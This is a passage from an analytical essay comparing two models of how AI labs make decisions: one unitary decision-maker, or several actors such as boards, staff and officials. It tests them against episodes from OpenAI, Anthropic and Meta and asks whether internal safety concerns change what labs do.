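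| Episode | One decision-maker predicts | Several actors predict | What happened | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | A fast-growing lab keeps its successful chief executive | Directors who distrust him can dismiss him, and staff can undo it | Dismissal, then return in four days | Several actors, though both predict the return |
| OpenAI's compute promise to its Superalignment team, 2023–24 | The chips go to products and bigger models | The team wins chips by threatening to leave | Leaders refused its requests, and the team's leaders left | One decision-maker |
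| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | The lab drops it if rivals make no similar promise | Staff who joined because of it make leaders keep it | Anthropic dropped it, without a public staff revolt | One decision-maker |
| Meta and children's safety, to August 2026 | The controlling founder's view prevails | Shareholders who object win changes | Meta resisted them, then settled for up to $18 billion | One decision-maker, until the settlement |
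| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Anthropic sells its best models | Officials can stop the sales, and talks depend on who attends | Both models off the market for 19 days | Several actors |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | A delay short enough to protect the lead | A delay long enough to satisfy worried staff | At least six weeks | Neither |

The single-decision-maker model works when a lab's leaders can carry out a decision themselves. They can reassign chips or rewrite a voluntary policy without anyone else's consent, so people who object can only complain or leave. The model fails when a decision needs other people's cooperation. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they needed 770 people to keep working for his successor.

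Commercial pressure also makes a lab behave more like one person, because it gives people with different views a common interest. Executives, investors and employees with shares all gain when a model sells well. In November 2023, OpenAI's pending share sale put the staff on the same side as Altman and Microsoft, against a board whose three outside directors held no shares. An analyst who assumed only that OpenAI would pursue growth would have expected Altman to end up in charge, but would not have expected his dismissal and could not have explained why a new board replaced the old one.

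The June withdrawal supports the account with several actors less than it seems to. A race model with one decision-maker per lab can treat the government as a penalty for releasing a model, as in the earlier example of an audience that punishes racing. But it can't capture the change of negotiator. If officials' trust depended on whether Amodei or Brown turned up, a penalty that is the same for the whole company is the wrong description.

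A lab protecting its lead could accept a six-week pretraining delay, and a delay of that length might also reassure staff. Only internal plans from before the decision could show which consideration determined the length.

These comparisons have two biases. Predictions written after the event can make either account look good, especially the one with several actors, which has more details to adjust. The episodes also all became public, and disputes inside a lab are more likely to become public than decisions everybody accepts. This second bias should favour the account with several actors, so the unitary account's three successes count for more than they would in a random sample. The spread of founder control should make the unitary account more accurate. Fewer people can overrule founders who hold 50.1 percent of the vote, although no vote can stop a researcher from resigning.

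### Does concern inside a lab change what it does?

Defenders of the unitary model can accept that many people at the labs sincerely fear what they are building. They argue that this fear hardly ever affects a large decision. In their view, a lab pays for safety research, publishes policies and hires thoughtful people as long as none of this slows it much. When a safety measure would hold back its models, leaders drop or weaken it. Employees who can't accept this quit, and the lab replaces them with people who can.

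This can happen even when leaders are sincere. If they believe that careless rivals would take over if their own lab fell behind, staying ahead will always look like the responsible choice. An outsider could then predict the lab's behaviour just as well by assuming that its leaders only wanted to win.

There is ample evidence for this argument. OpenAI's alignment team never got its chips, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when rivals kept racing, and Google abandoned its pledge on weapons. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, contends that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early staff and investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing that frontier. The post also finds no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop building larger models.

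Part of the reply is that labs have made some expensive choices. Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in April 2026, and it refused the Pentagon's terms without knowing that a court would later rule in its favour. Defenders of the single-decision-maker model can answer that better security protects a lab's most valuable asset and that the quarrel with the Pentagon won public sympathy. The refusal is harder for them to explain, because before the ruling the company faced an angry government with power over its contracts and exports. A lab that cared only about growth would have had good reason to accept the terms.

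Leaders may also have dropped some plans because they expected staff to object, but that doesn't mean staff influence explains every month without open objections.

A better reply is that some safety measures burden a lab far less than others, so the argument proves less than it appears to. If the speed of capability research rises with the square root of compute, moving 5 percent of a lab's compute to alignment research would slow capability research by about 2.5 percent, or nine days a year. A review that made every project 5 percent longer would add 18 days a year and annoy every team that had to wait for it. Capability researchers may complain about losing chips, but they are likely to fight much harder against a missed release date. Safety staff who ask for compute or access to models could therefore win substantial concessions at a lab that would never agree to a long delay, and 5 percent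 of a leading lab's research compute can support a lot of research.

The single-decision-maker model is probably right about long delays and other sacrifices that threaten a lab's position, but wrong about measures that require smaller sacrifices. The public record contains no case of a lab making a major sacrifice because its staff objected on safety grounds before anyone outside knew. In the best-documented example of staff forcing a lab to act, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the directors did not trust.
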